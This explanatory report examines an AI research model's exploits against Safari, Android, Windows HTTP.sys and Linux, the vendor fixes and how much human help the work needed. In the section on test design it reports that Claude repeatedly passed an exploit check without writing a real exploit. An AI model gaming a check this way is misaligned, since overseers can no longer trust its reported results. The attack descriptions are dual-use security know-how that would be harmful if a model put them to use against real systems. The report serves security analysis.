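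Anthropic has kept the exploit private. But within two days of its post, according to Heaton, someone had put code on GitHub that described how to trigger the flaw. Triggering a flaw is much easier than using it to take control, and on 9 November BaseFortify knew of no public exploit that gave remote root access and no confirmed attacks. The lack of confirmed attacks is only moderately reassuring, because an intruder with root can delete much of the evidence.

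Some machines will stay vulnerable long after Ubuntu's main releases are fixed. Heaton mentions network storage devices and other appliances with Linux built in, which depend on their makers for updates. Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, use the kernel of the machine they run on. An administrator who replaces a container with a newer one may therefore wrongly think the flaw is fixed.

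On 2 November, Canonical still listed the fix as pending for Ubuntu 16.04, 18.04 and 20.04. Only machines with an Ubuntu Pro subscription will receive it. The subscription is free for up to five machines, but someone has to sign up for it, and a server that has run the same system since 2016 may have no one looking after it.

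## Safari, Android and Windows: stolen data and crashed servers

Of the research model's other three exploits, the ones for Safari and Android copy a victim's private data, and the one for Windows crashes a server. None gives the attacker full control of a machine.

### Safari: the rule that keeps websites apart

Most people stay signed in to several websites at once. When someone signs in to a bank, the bank's server gives the browser a *session cookie*, a long random value that the browser sends back with each later request. The bank treats any request with that cookie as coming from the customer, so the customer doesn't have to type a password on every page.

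A script on one web page can make the browser request data from other websites. A recipe site could request the visitor's bank statement, and if the browser attached the bank's cookie, the bank would send it. The *same-origin policy* stops the recipe site from reading the reply. It lets a script read data only from its own *origin*, which in practice means the website it came from. (Strictly, an origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port number.) Browsers have had this rule since the 1990s, and online banking and webmail would not be safe without it.

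In *Claude AI Builds One-Click Chrome and 0-Click Linux Exploit Chains*, Baran (2026) explains that the research model's Safari exploit let a malicious page read the email or bank account of a visitor who was signed in. The page did this by reading the browsing history, cookies and sessions that Safari had saved on the device.

An attacker can often copy a stolen session cookie to his own computer and use the victim's account without the password or a code sent to the victim's phone. If the cookie is for an email account, he could read and send messages, and often reset the victim's passwords on other sites. Banks usually ask for another confirmation before they transfer money, which limits the damage there.

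The exploit began with a use-after-free in JavaScriptCore, which runs JavaScript in Safari as V8 does in Chrome. It also had to get past Gigacage, a defence that confines some kinds of data to reserved areas of memory. Safari displays web pages inside a sandbox. The exploit reached the saved files through a second flaw, in how the sandboxed part exchanges messages with the rest of the browser.

According to Baran, Anthropic points out that this exploit never needed to run the attacker's own code. Every step of the Chrome exploit, by contrast, led towards running a program. Browser makers have worked hard to stop attackers from running their own code, but those defences do little against an exploit that only reads data. For many victims, the result would be nearly as bad as an attacker running code on their device, because their email and bank accounts matter more to them than the files stored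 there.

The attack requires only that the victim visit one malicious page while signed in to a site with data worth stealing. People who sign out of their bank after each visit would have had less data at risk, but few people sign out of their email.

### Apple's repair, and whether it took a day

The Hacker News reports that Apple released the fix on 29 June 2026. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.5.2 and iPadOS 26.5.2* (2026) lists the iPhone and iPad flaws fixed in the update and gives credits for nearly all of them. Only one credit mentions Anthropic. It goes to Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini "with Claude" for CVE-2026-43715, a use-after-free in WebKit, the browser engine that contains JavaScriptCore.

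CVE-2026-43715 is probably the flaw the exploit starts with, since the type of flaw, the software and the finders all match. But Apple doesn't mention Anthropic's exploit, so this is an inference.

The second flaw is harder to find in Apple's notes. Two entries describe flaws that let a malicious website steal data from other sites, which sounds much like what Anthropic's exploit did, but Apple credits both to other people. Someone else may have reported the second flaw before Anthropic did, or Apple may have fixed it in another update. Either way, fixing the use-after-free would have stopped this exploit.

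Zero Day Initiative's *The June 2026 Apple Security Update Review* (2026) shows that Apple fixed CVE-2026-43715 on iPhones, iPads and Macs, and in the separate Safari update. Nearly all iPhone browsers, including Chrome, use WebKit, so iPhone users who avoided Safari may also have needed the update.

Baran writes that Apple "confirmed the report the same day and shipped a fix", but this gives a time only for the confirmation, so the fix may have taken longer than a day. Unlike Google, Apple does not publish the dates it receives reports.

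Apple's engineers may well have written the repair for CVE-2026-43715 on the day they received the report, but users almost certainly waited longer for it. Apple's notes list each WebKit flaw's number in the project's bug tracker, which assigns numbers in order. This flaw's number is 313577, and 20 of the other 30 numbers in the notes are higher, so Apple released the repair together with repairs for 20 flaws that had entered the tracker later.

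Apple also says the fixes in this update first appeared in test versions of its next update, iOS 26.6. According to MacRumors' *Apple Released iOS 26.5.2 Security Fixes Early to Thwart AI-Assisted Hacks* (2026), Apple gave developers the second test version on 15 June, three weeks after the first. A fix that was already in the first version would have taken about five weeks to reach ordinary users.

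That wait is another patch gap, because anyone can install a test version and look for what Apple changed. Apple had planned to hold these fixes for iOS 26.6. It told Reuters that it released them early because AI speeds up the development of hacking tools, so it needed to deliver fixes to customers sooner after making them public.

Apple said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaws in an attack, and it didn't say which of them made the release urgent. MacRumors notes that Apple belongs to Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic gives selected organisations a restricted model for finding flaws. Apple has used Mythos Preview to search its own software, but it is unknown whether this influenced the early release.

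Apple's notes gave readers little reason to worry about CVE-2026-43715 in particular. Apple wrote only that malicious web content "may lead to memory corruption", and it doesn't publish severity scores. Zero Day Initiative therefore had to guess which of the 37 flaws in the June updates were the most serious. It chose two in the kernel and two that let websites get content out of the sandbox, but not the flaw that Anthropic had reported. This was a sensible reading of the notes, since use-after-free flaws are common in browser engines and an attacker can usually do little with one alone.

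Other researchers were also using AI to find flaws in Apple's software. SecurityWeek counted at least four flaws in the update that people at Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have found with AI. Apple's credits for a fifth list nine people and mention GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. With so many people credited for one flaw, others may soon find a flaw that one researcher keeps secret.

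Anthropic described the Safari exploit 120 days after Apple released the fix, so iPhones that install updates automatically would have had the fix for months.

### Android: what a locked phone protects

The research model's Android exploit copied photos and other files from a locked Pixel 9, one of Google's own phones, through its USB port.

A locked Android phone protects its files in two ways. It encrypts them with keys that depend partly on the owner's passcode, so a thief who removes the memory chip gets only scrambled data. Its software also blocks access to the files until someone unlocks the screen.

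Encryption gives its full protection only until the owner first unlocks the phone after a restart. The phone then keeps the keys for most files in memory so that apps can keep working while the screen is locked, for example to back up photos or show who is calling. A phone in daily use is nearly always in this state, where software checks are the main protection against a thief reading the files.

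The test phone had very probably been unlocked since it started, though the press accounts don't include this detail. Otherwise, the phone could not have decrypted the photos itself, and the exploit would also have had to defeat the encryption.

The latest version of Google's Android allows 20 guesses at a passcode, down from 1,800 (Pritchard, 2026, *Android 17 drops lockscreen guess limits from 1,800 to 20*). This cuts a thief's chance of guessing a random four-digit code from 18% to 0.2%. The real chances are higher, because many people choose a birthday or an easy pattern. But the new limit would not have stopped Anthropic's exploit, which bypassed the lock screen without guessing the passcode.

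The exploit used the phone's USB port. A thief who plugs a locked phone into a computer should only be able to charge it. To copy files, the owner normally has to unlock the phone and allow the connection. Baran says that the research model combined three flaws to get past the block on USB data, the step in which the owner authorises a computer, and the check of a six-digit code.

From Baran's description, the three flaws look like logic errors in the checks rather than memory corruption. If so, the protections that made the Chrome exploit so difficult, such as address randomisation, would not have helped, because the phone's software would have been working normally when it sent the files to someone without permission to access them.

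Lock screens are especially prone to such mistakes because a locked phone must still allow some actions, and each one needs its own checks. The phone must allow emergency calls, and most owners also want to take photos, control their music and connect to their car without typing a passcode. Baran mentions that researchers had earlier found a way past Android's lock screen through its driving mode.

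### Who could use the Android exploit

An attacker has to hold the phone and connect a cable to it. InternetUA's *Зламав Chrome, Windows і Android за секунди* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, also gives this condition. It limits the harm considerably, because the attacker has to work through phones one at a time, while a malicious web page can reach thousands of people in a day.

People often lose their phones, though, and lock screens are meant to protect their data when they do. The exploit would also be useful to people with temporary access to a particular phone, such as a violent partner, a dishonest repairer or a border guard. Several companies sell police forces tools that extract data from locked phones, so there is an established market for exploits of this kind.

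No report suggests that the exploit revealed the passcode or gave lasting control of the phone. If the owner got the phone back, the attacker would not necessarily be able to monitor how they used it afterward. But the attacker would keep the copied photos and files, and the owner might never find out that they had been copied.

### A repair without a public record

Android is the least well-documented of the five cases because The Hacker News found no public record of Google's fix. The press accounts give no CVE, release or date for it. For the other four, a user or administrator can look up a release or a CVE and check whether a device has the fix.

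Google's regular security bulletins, which are separate for Android and Pixel phones, list most flaws by CVE with only a few words of description. The repair could be in one of them without being recognisable or credited to Anthropic. Google could also have made the change without assigning a CVE, as software makers sometimes do when they consider a change an improvement rather than a repair. The lack of a record is therefore not good evidence that Google left the flaws open, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it fixed them.

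The gap matters most to people with other makes of phone. Samsung, Xiaomi and many other companies modify Android for their own phones. If the three flaws were in shared Android code, a very large number of phones may have needed the repair, and each maker would have had to deliver it. Other phones need no repair if the flaws were in software that only Pixel phones have. The reports mention tests only on a Pixel 9, and *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) describes the same phone.

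Pixel owners can install the latest update, which should contain the fix. Anyone who expects to lose control of their phone, at a border for instance, can also switch it off first. This removes the encryption keys from memory, so whoever takes the phone has to get past the encryption as well as the software checks.

### Windows: HTTP/3 and a server that keeps crashing

The Windows exploit crashes servers that accept requests over HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol browsers use to request web pages. Earlier versions use TCP, which delivers all data in order. If one packet goes missing, everything behind it waits, even if the packet belongs to a small picture that the rest of the page does not need.

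HTTP/3 replaces TCP with QUIC, a newer protocol that sends the parts of a page as separate streams, so a lost packet delays only its own stream. QUIC also sets up the connection and its encryption together, while older versions of HTTP do this in two stages. Pages therefore start to load sooner, especially on a poor mobile connection.

SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-33096* explains that HTTP.sys, a component of the Windows kernel, reads incoming web requests before passing them to programs such as IIS, Microsoft's web server. This design is fast, but it makes mistakes more serious. Windows closes an ordinary program that tries to read memory it cannot use, but it may stop the whole machine if the kernel does the same.

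The Windows flaw is an *out-of-bounds read*, a mistake in which a program reads past the end of the memory that holds its data. Another such flaw, Heartbleed, let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of web servers in 2014. Microsoft rated the Windows flaw as having a high effect on the system's availability but none on the secrecy or accuracy of data, according to STAR Labs' *Windows HTTP.sys* (2026).

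Baran reports that a few packets, sent again each time the server restarts, are enough to keep it down.

Attackers more often take servers offline by flooding them with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers. That costs money, and specialist companies can absorb or filter much of the traffic. An attacker with the Windows exploit needs very little traffic. If a server takes three minutes to restart, he can keep it offline by crashing it about 20 times an hour, which he could do from a single computer on an ordinary home connection. That would probably not trigger a filter designed to detect unusual amounts of traffic.

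Spare servers might not help much either. Many companies run several identical machines so that one can take over when another fails, but they all have the same flaw, so an attacker can crash each in turn. A single crash costs a shop a few minutes of sales, but repeated crashes over a day could shut down a booking system or cut a hospital off from its records, even though no data would be stolen.

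The attacker needs no login or user action, only to send packets to a server that answers HTTP/3. Unlike multipath TCP in Go programs, HTTP/3 is off by default in Windows Server 2022. An administrator has to turn it on, so most people who ran vulnerable Windows servers probably knew they had it.

### Microsoft's April advisory

Press reports match the exploit to CVE-2026-33096, which Microsoft fixed in its regular monthly updates on 14 April 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33096* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a CVSS score of 7.5. The formula used above for the Linux flaw adds 3.89 for an easy attack and 3.60 for an attack that only stops the machine, and CVSS rounds the total of 7.49 up to 7.5. The score is higher than Red Hat's first score for the Linux flaw because this attack does not depend on lucky timing.

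Microsoft rated the flaw "Important", one step below its highest rating, according to GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-33096* (2026), a copy of the April advisory. STAR Labs adds that Microsoft knew of no attacks and considered exploitation "less likely". In June, a public forecasting system estimated the chance of an attack within 30 days at about 1%. Cybersecurity Help's *Remote denial of service in Microsoft IIS HTTP.sys driver* (2026) rated the flaw "Medium".

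These forecasts are estimates of what attackers will do, so Anthropic's working exploit does not prove them wrong. A criminal earns less from crashing a server than from stealing its data. But an exploit becomes more likely when building one takes less skill, so a forecast based on attackers' past behavior may be too low once attackers have capable models.

According to Baran, Anthropic describes a flaw in the Windows kernel's QUIC code, while the official description mentions only HTTP.sys. Both descriptions could easily refer to the same flaw, although Baran treats them as a mismatch. Cybersecurity Help says the flaw appears when HTTP.sys handles HTTP/3 requests, all of which arrive over QUIC.

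The list of affected systems supports this explanation. SentinelOne lists Windows 11 and the server versions from 2022 onwards. Windows Server 2019 also runs HTTP.sys but is not on the list, and a flaw in the component's older code would probably have affected it too. Windows Server 2022 was the first server version with HTTP/3 built in, so a flaw in HTTP/3 handling would affect exactly the listed versions.

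It is less certain that Anthropic found the flaw. The Hacker News points out that the CVE record doesn't name a finder. CVE records don't have to, so this is weak evidence against Anthropic's account. But there is also less evidence for it than with Safari, Chrome or Linux, where Apple, Google and the kernel's developers credit Anthropic's staff.

It is also slightly unclear how the dates fit together. Anthropic said in its post of 27 October that it had used the research model "over the past few months", but Microsoft released the repair more than six months earlier, on 14 April, and must have known about the flaw before then. MITRE's *HTTP.sys Denial of Service Vulnerability* (2026), the official CVE record, shows that Microsoft reserved the identifier on 17 March. Companies can reserve identifiers in advance, so Microsoft may have received the report somewhat later.

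If both accounts are right, Anthropic was already using the research model, or an early version of it, by about the time it announced Mythos Preview in April. Somebody else may instead have reported the same flaw to Microsoft first. Nothing published so far shows which explanation is correct.

The Windows case also shows that the research model could work without source code. Anyone can read the code of Linux and WebKit, and most of the code of Chrome and Android, but Microsoft keeps the Windows code secret. Baran reports that the model found the flaw by reverse engineering part of Windows with Ghidra, a free tool that turns a finished program back into something closer to readable code. Secrecy has made finding flaws slower and more expensive for skilled attackers, though it has never stopped them. A model that can do the tedious part takes away some of that protection.

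### How many Windows servers were exposed

Anthropic believes several million such servers are reachable from the internet, according to Baran. Neither Baran nor The Hacker News gives an independent count or explains how Anthropic arrived at the figure.

A researcher could make a rough estimate by sending harmless HTTP/3 requests to many internet addresses and seeing which servers reply. Telling which of them run Windows is difficult. Many websites also pay a company such as Cloudflare to answer visitors for them. The reply then comes from that company's machines, which do not use HTTP.sys, and an attacker usually cannot send packets directly to the Windows server behind them.

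Several million seems a little high, because many administrators have to turn on HTTP/3 themselves. It's possible, since some web hosts may enable it on all their machines at once, but the figure is best read as Anthropic's own estimate.

The estimate also counts servers that accept HTTP/3, whether or not an attacker could still crash them in October. Microsoft's monthly updates are cumulative, so a server that had installed any of them since 14 April had the fix. Administrators often delay server updates because installing them requires a restart, but a six-month delay is unusual on a maintained server.

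Administrators who could not install the update could simply turn off HTTP/3. Browsers then return to an older version of HTTP, and visitors lose only a little speed. Canonical's objection to similar advice for Linux is weaker here if the flaw occurs only in the handling of HTTP/3 requests, as Cybersecurity Help says.

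## How the work was divided between the model and people

Anthropic says the research model needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement" to build the five exploits. The Hacker News quotes both phrases and points out that the company does not break down what a person did at each step. That detail affects how dangerous such a model would be, because a model that works alone could help almost anyone who has access to it, while one that needs an expert's help would mainly make experts faster.

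"Initial prompting" can cover very different amounts of help. One prompt might ask the model to find any way for a web page to gain access to the rest of the computer. Another might tell it to look for race conditions in the part of Chrome that stores copies of websites' files. The writer of the second prompt would already have narrowed the search to a small part of a huge program, which is often much of the work.

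A month of an expert's time is "little" compared with the two to three years that Dolan-Gavitt estimated for a Chrome exploit chain, but a criminal who doesn't know such an expert could not supply that time.

People can also contribute expertise by training a model for the task. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The same may well be true of the research model, though a model built for research could have had special training.

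### The jobs that people kept

People had to choose the five platforms and define success on each. They also had to provide a Mac, the test servers and a phone, write the prompts, give the model its tools and pay for the computing. Afterwards, Anthropic's staff reported the flaws to the software makers.

Most of these jobs take little skill, but choosing what to attack can take a lot, because an experienced researcher knows which parts of a program are new, complicated or poorly tested. It is unclear whether Anthropic's staff chose only the platforms or also pointed the model to particular features.

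The work varied by platform. For Linux and WebKit, the model could read the published source code. Anthropic has described how an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, does this. For example, it studies past fixes and looks for similar bugs that remain. For Windows, the model first had to convert the compiled program back into readable code.

The Pixel 9 in the Android tests probably took more of people's time than the other targets. A server can run as a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that software can restore within seconds, so a model can crash it hundreds of times without anyone's help. A phone that restarts stays encrypted until someone enters the passcode. Unless the team automated that step, someone had to be nearby to unlock the phone whenever a failed attempt restarted it.

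In *To the Frontier and Back Again*, McIntosh (2026), a researcher outside Anthropic, gives a more detailed record of similar work on Windows. He used Claude Opus 4.8, a model available to customers, and logged the search from the first request. It began with an empty folder and a goal. After 76 minutes, the model had confirmed a previously unknown flaw in a Windows service with elevated rights. Setting up the tools took about an hour of that time, and reading code took 13 minutes. One agent (a copy of the model working on its own task) reported the flaw, and the agent supervising it checked the claim independently.

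McIntosh still says the work required a human, and he has more than 15 years of experience. The 76 minutes run only until the model confirmed the flaw by reading the code, before it had a working attack. But his log shows how quickly a model can do the tedious part of the job on closed-source software, which makes Anthropic's claim about Windows easier to believe.

### Telling a real exploit from a plausible report

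Language models can write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist, and an expert may need hours to refute one. Mozilla acknowledges in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* that AI bug reports have a mixed record. It found Anthropic's reports useful because they came with tests its engineers could run themselves.

A working exploit is even easier to check, because the test is whether Calculator opens. The test can also run automatically, so a model can try an idea and, if it fails, try another with nobody present. Without an automatic test, a person would have to read every attempt.

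Designing the test takes skill. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Anthropic gave the model a virtual machine and a program that checked its attempts. To pass, an exploit had to read a secret file that the engine should not be able to reach and save a copy in a particular place.

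Claude repeatedly found ways to pass the check without writing a real exploit, so the researchers strengthened the check several times. They ran the test about 350 times and varied the hints about which code to examine. When an exploit finally passed, they analyzed it by hand to make sure it was genuine.

Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude had done this with "minimal hand holding". That fairly describes the successful run, in which the model worked out the exploit itself. But people had done the skilled work of designing and repairing the check, writing the hints and analysing the result. The phrase "little human involvement" in October could easily leave out a similar amount of work.

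A successful test can also mislead if its conditions are too easy. McIntosh warns that it is not enough to reach a flaw using a *debugger*, a tool for pausing a program and changing its data as it runs. A researcher can use it to put the program into a state that no real attacker could cause. Anthropic's Chrome demonstration avoided this problem by using an ordinary copy of the browser and starting from a web page.

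Most of what a search produces is much less clear than an exploit that opens Calculator. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had several hundred crashes he had not had time to check, and that he was withholding them from the Linux kernel's developers until he had. The model could produce possible flaws faster than he could confirm them, so there were too few people to check them.

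Google has published figures that show how few of an AI system's bug reports can remain after review. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, counts 441 reports on V8 filed between April and September 2026 by BigSleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws. BigSleep runs once a day, reviews new code changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Google classed 95 of the reports as vulnerabilities, and 45 of those led to a repair and were neither duplicates nor descriptions of intended behaviour.

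Many of the other reports described real bugs with little effect on security. This problem is not unique to AI, since the same sorting reduced 316 reports from Fuzzilli, an older tool that tests V8 with generated programs, to 37 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's total of 62 Chrome flaws was counted after this kind of sorting, since each flaw had a CVE and a fix. The number of candidates that Anthropic's staff and Google's engineers rejected would show how much work the sorting took.

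### How much depends on the system around the model

A model searches only when the software around it, often called a *harness*, gives it a task. The harness also provides tools, passes results from one run to the next and selects which findings to examine again. If the harness contains most of the expertise, much of the credit for an exploit belongs to the people who built the harness.

Lair (2026) argues in *From AI Agents to RCE* that the advantage lies in the system, not the model. He works at Quarkslab, a French security company, which built a harness that divides the work into stages: mapping the program, analysing it, checking the suspected flaws, combining them and writing the exploit. Quarkslab used it on FreeRDP, a free program for controlling a computer remotely, and found flaws that an attacker could combine to achieve remote code execution. A human researcher checked the findings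 and guided the process throughout.

A researcher writing for APNIC (2026), the organisation that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, similarly argues that restricted models such as Mythos Preview are not the only ones that can find new flaws. He reached this conclusion after building a flaw-finding harness on top of his own open-source software and running it with ordinary commercial models.

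According to VentureBeat, Anthropic had earlier used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 flaws in open-source software, with no special harness or instructions. The model had a virtual machine, standard tools and the code. It also removed duplicates from its findings and ranked them before any person looked, tasks that people might otherwise have built into a harness.

That search concentrated on memory corruption, though, because it is the easiest kind of flaw to confirm. Standard tools detect it when it happens, so the model gets a clear answer without anyone designing a special test. The same approach might fail on *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks a rule about how it should work but shows no outward sign of it. The Android flaws appear to be logic bugs.

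*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) explains the difference through the rules that bugs break. Some rules, such as those for safe memory use, apply to every program, so one tool can check them everywhere. Others are specific to one program, such as an election system's rule that each voter votes only once. A tool cannot check such a rule until someone tells it what the program is for.

An earlier Anthropic project tried to get around this with a fairly structured method. An agent read a program's names, comments and documentation to infer what each part should always do, then wrote tests for those rules. For example, it could infer from a sorting function's name that the function should never lose an item from a list.

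On 2 December 2026, five weeks after announcing the exploits, Anthropic published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, which compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. An *oracle* is an automatic check that shows when a program has gone wrong. The researchers tried to detect bugs that were already public and to find new ones, and the simplest methods worked best. Two of the paper's four authors, Carlini and Milad Nasr, are the people Apple credits for the Safari flaw.

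Searching for old bugs and searching for new ones make up for each other's weaknesses. With an old bug, the researchers know the right answer and can count how often each method finds it, but the model's training data may have included a description of the bug. New bugs don't have that problem, but somebody has to judge whether each finding is real.

This result makes Anthropic's account of the October work more plausible. If simple methods do best even on bugs that no standard tool can detect, the company may not have needed an elaborate harness with a lot of human expertise built into it. But the study is about finding bugs, and the research model also had to turn them into exploits. Each step in the Chrome chain depended on the one before it, so a system that records progress and divides up the work could help much more there than in a search for single bugs.

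The disagreement may also come partly from differences between the models. A weaker model may lose track of a long task unless a harness breaks it into stages, while a stronger one can plan the stages itself. If so, Lair could be right about the models he used and Anthropic about its own. Each side's conclusion also suits its business or project, since Anthropic sells models, Quarkslab sells expertise, and the researcher writing for APNIC is promoting his own software. The best test would be to have the same model build the same exploit chain, once with a simple set-up and once with an elaborate one.

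Finding 62 serious flaws in one browser probably took a great many runs, and without a record of earlier findings, many of those runs would have found the same flaws again. Keeping such a record takes much less security expertise than telling the model where to look.

### The missing figures

Most of the numbers in press accounts of the October work are about its results, such as the 62 flaws in Chrome and the 53 minutes the finished Linux exploit took to run. They do not include how long the model took to write that exploit. Neither The Hacker News nor Baran reports what the work cost, how many attempts the model made, how often it failed or how many hours people spent on it.

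The number of attempts matters because the same model can give different results each time it tries the same task. Dullien, a security researcher at OpenAI, points out in the talk *An age of experimentation* (2026) that adding a language model to a process makes it partly random. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, found that the results of repeated scans of the same code varied widely (*A prompt that finds deep logic bugs, and the pipeline we built*, 2026).

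A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts has a 95% chance of building at least one working exploit in 300 attempts. A video of that exploit would look the same as one from a model that succeeds half the time.

A low success rate is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker with an automatic check can run the other 299 attempts unattended. The rate then mainly affects the cost. It would matter much more if a person had to examine every failure, which is one reason the number of attempts is hard to interpret without the number of human hours.

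Anthropic has published such figures before. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that several hundred runs of the Firefox test cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, or about $2,000 per exploit. If there were 350 runs and each exploit came from a separate run, about one run in 175 succeeded. These figures showed that the model could produce working exploits, though unreliably, and that trying was cheap enough for an attacker.

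The Firefox figures are little evidence about the research model's costs, because those exploits worked only with the browser's sandbox removed. Google's top reward of $250,000 is a useful benchmark for the cost of the Chrome exploit. If such an exploit chain costs well under that to produce, anyone with access to the model could make money by building chains and reporting them, and a criminal could afford one too. Google has not worked out comparable costs for its own tools, BigSleep and Fuzzilli. Groß says their cost per bug can't yet be compared fairly, because nobody has tuned either tool to be economical.

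The time each exploit took to build would show how quickly an attacker with such a model could respond to a newly published patch. Anthropic's phrase "past few months" gives only a loose upper limit on that time. An exploit that takes a day to build seriously threatens servers that wait weeks for a patch, while one that takes three months would usually come too late.

Knowing which targets the model failed to exploit would show how far the result extends beyond the five cases. Five successes from five targets would suggest that the model can attack most widely used software, while five from fifty would still be impressive but would mean it had failed on most of them. The Windows case may be a partial failure, since attackers usually want more than a crash and the model may have tried to get further.

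The number of human hours and the skill of the people who worked them are the details reported least often. An hour from someone like Carlini, who has found flaws in browsers for a living, can save a model days of searching in the wrong place. Anthropic could test how much this expertise matters by giving the research model to employees with no security training and asking them to build the same exploits. If they succeeded about as often as the Frontier Red Team, "little human involvement" would accurately describe the expertise required as well as the hours.

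## How the result compares with other AI models

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could find serious flaws in Firefox but hardly ever turned one into a working exploit. In April, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times when the test was repeated. The research model's five exploits continue this rapid improvement, though Mythos Preview had already done much of the same kind of work.

### Two exploits in March, 181 in April

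Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, according to Ben Asher and colleagues. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. The model reported its first flaw, a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine, after 20 minutes. By the time the researchers had checked it and told Mozilla, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the program. It went on to scan nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports.

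Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at the exploit test described above. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, which gave defenders an advantage, but they thought this gap was unlikely to last very long.

It lasted about a month, until *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported on 7 April that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in the same test. In 29 more attempts, the model gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but did not produce a full exploit. The paper doesn't give the total number of attempts. If Mythos Preview made about 350, as Opus 4.6 did, its success rate was about 52%, compared with about 0.6% for Opus 4.6.

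Both models attacked a test program that imitates the part of Firefox that handles web pages but lacks the browser's sandbox and other layered defences. This makes the comparison between them fair, but October's Chrome exploit faced a much harder test. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, many of which must have exploited the same flaws, because Opus 4.6 had found only 22 vulnerabilities.

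Anthropic also tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects. Each model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where the programs take in data, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes from 1 (an ordinary crash) to 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and a few at levels 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten programs.

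Minor crashes a little more than doubled, while cases of full control rose from zero to ten. The model therefore improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Ten successes in 7,000 attempts is still far below the rate in the Firefox test, where the model started with flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found.

### What Mythos Preview had done by April

Mythos Preview also attacked real software whose defences were switched on. In one case, it combined four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Carlini and colleagues write that the model found and exploited flaws in every major browser. They gave no details because the browser makers had not yet fixed the flaws.

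The model found the flaws that let it read and write the browser's memory without human help. Anthropic's staff then worked with it to turn one exploit into a web page that could read data from another site, such as the visitor's bank, and another into a page that could write directly to the operating system's kernel. The kernel exploit gained more access than the research model's Chrome exploit did in October, which started a program with only the user's rights.

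Without help after the initial request, Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's NFS server, which shares files over a network. After several hours, it had an exploit that let anyone on the internet gain root access without logging in. An independent security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with guidance from a person.

The FreeBSD flaw was unusually easy to exploit. The protections that normally stop this kind of attack did not cover that part of the code. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise its kernel's addresses, so the model did not need a second flaw to defeat that protection.

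Linux was much harder to exploit. Mythos Preview found memory corruption flaws in the kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. But even after several thousand scans of the code, the model could not exploit any of them remotely because of the kernel's layered defences.

The model did better when it started with an ordinary account on the machine. Anthropic gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws, and it chose 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts to use these flaws to gain root access succeeded. One of the exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

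Anthropic also had some evidence that people without security expertise could get exploits from Mythos Preview. Engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening to find a way to run code remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues don't say how often this worked or what software the engineers chose, so the anecdote can't replace a proper test.

### What October added

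The table sets the April results beside those Anthropic announced in October.

| Type of attack | Mythos Preview, April | Research model, October |
|---|---|---|
| Web page that attacks the computer | Could write to the kernel, after staff helped | Ran a program with the user's rights, through Chrome |
| Web page that reads other sites' data | Worked in an unnamed browser, after staff helped | Worked in Safari |
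| Taking over a Linux server remotely | Found flaws but exploited none | Gained root, if the server had a multipath TCP listener |
| Taking over another kind of server remotely | Gained root on FreeBSD | None announced |
| Getting past a phone's lock screen | Worked on an unnamed smartphone | Copied files from a locked Pixel 9 |
| Crashing a computer remotely | Worked on an unnamed operating system | Worked on Windows servers with HTTP/3 |

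The clearest advance is on Linux. Anthropic made a serious attempt in April and failed, but by October it had an exploit that gave root access without a login. A difference in the flaws used may partly explain this. The research model found a flaw it could use repeatedly without crashing the server, and the older model, Mythos Preview, might have been able to exploit that flaw too. Anthropic could check by giving Mythos Preview the same flaw and asking for an exploit.

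In April, Carlini and colleagues had already claimed working exploits for every major operating system and browser, so the range of targets was not new. Readers had to take most of the April claims on trust, because Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. In October Anthropic named the products, and outsiders could look up the fixes for four of the five. The October results are therefore better evidence, but this doesn't mean the research model is more capable.

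Some of the October cases may have begun with Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic listed a phone lock-screen bypass and a remote crash of an operating system among the exploits it was holding back, and said it had found flaws of both kinds in closed-source software. If the crash relied on the Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed a week later, that would explain why the fix came so early.

Nobody has published evidence that they are the same, and the types of attack are common enough that the similarity could be a coincidence. Anthropic can settle the question by releasing the documents that describe the exploits it held back. It has already published a *hash* of each document, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, so anyone could recalculate the hashes and confirm what Anthropic had in April.

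The October work may also have involved less human help than staff gave Mythos Preview on its browser exploits, but Anthropic's description of it is too brief to show how much less.

### Can small models find the same flaws?

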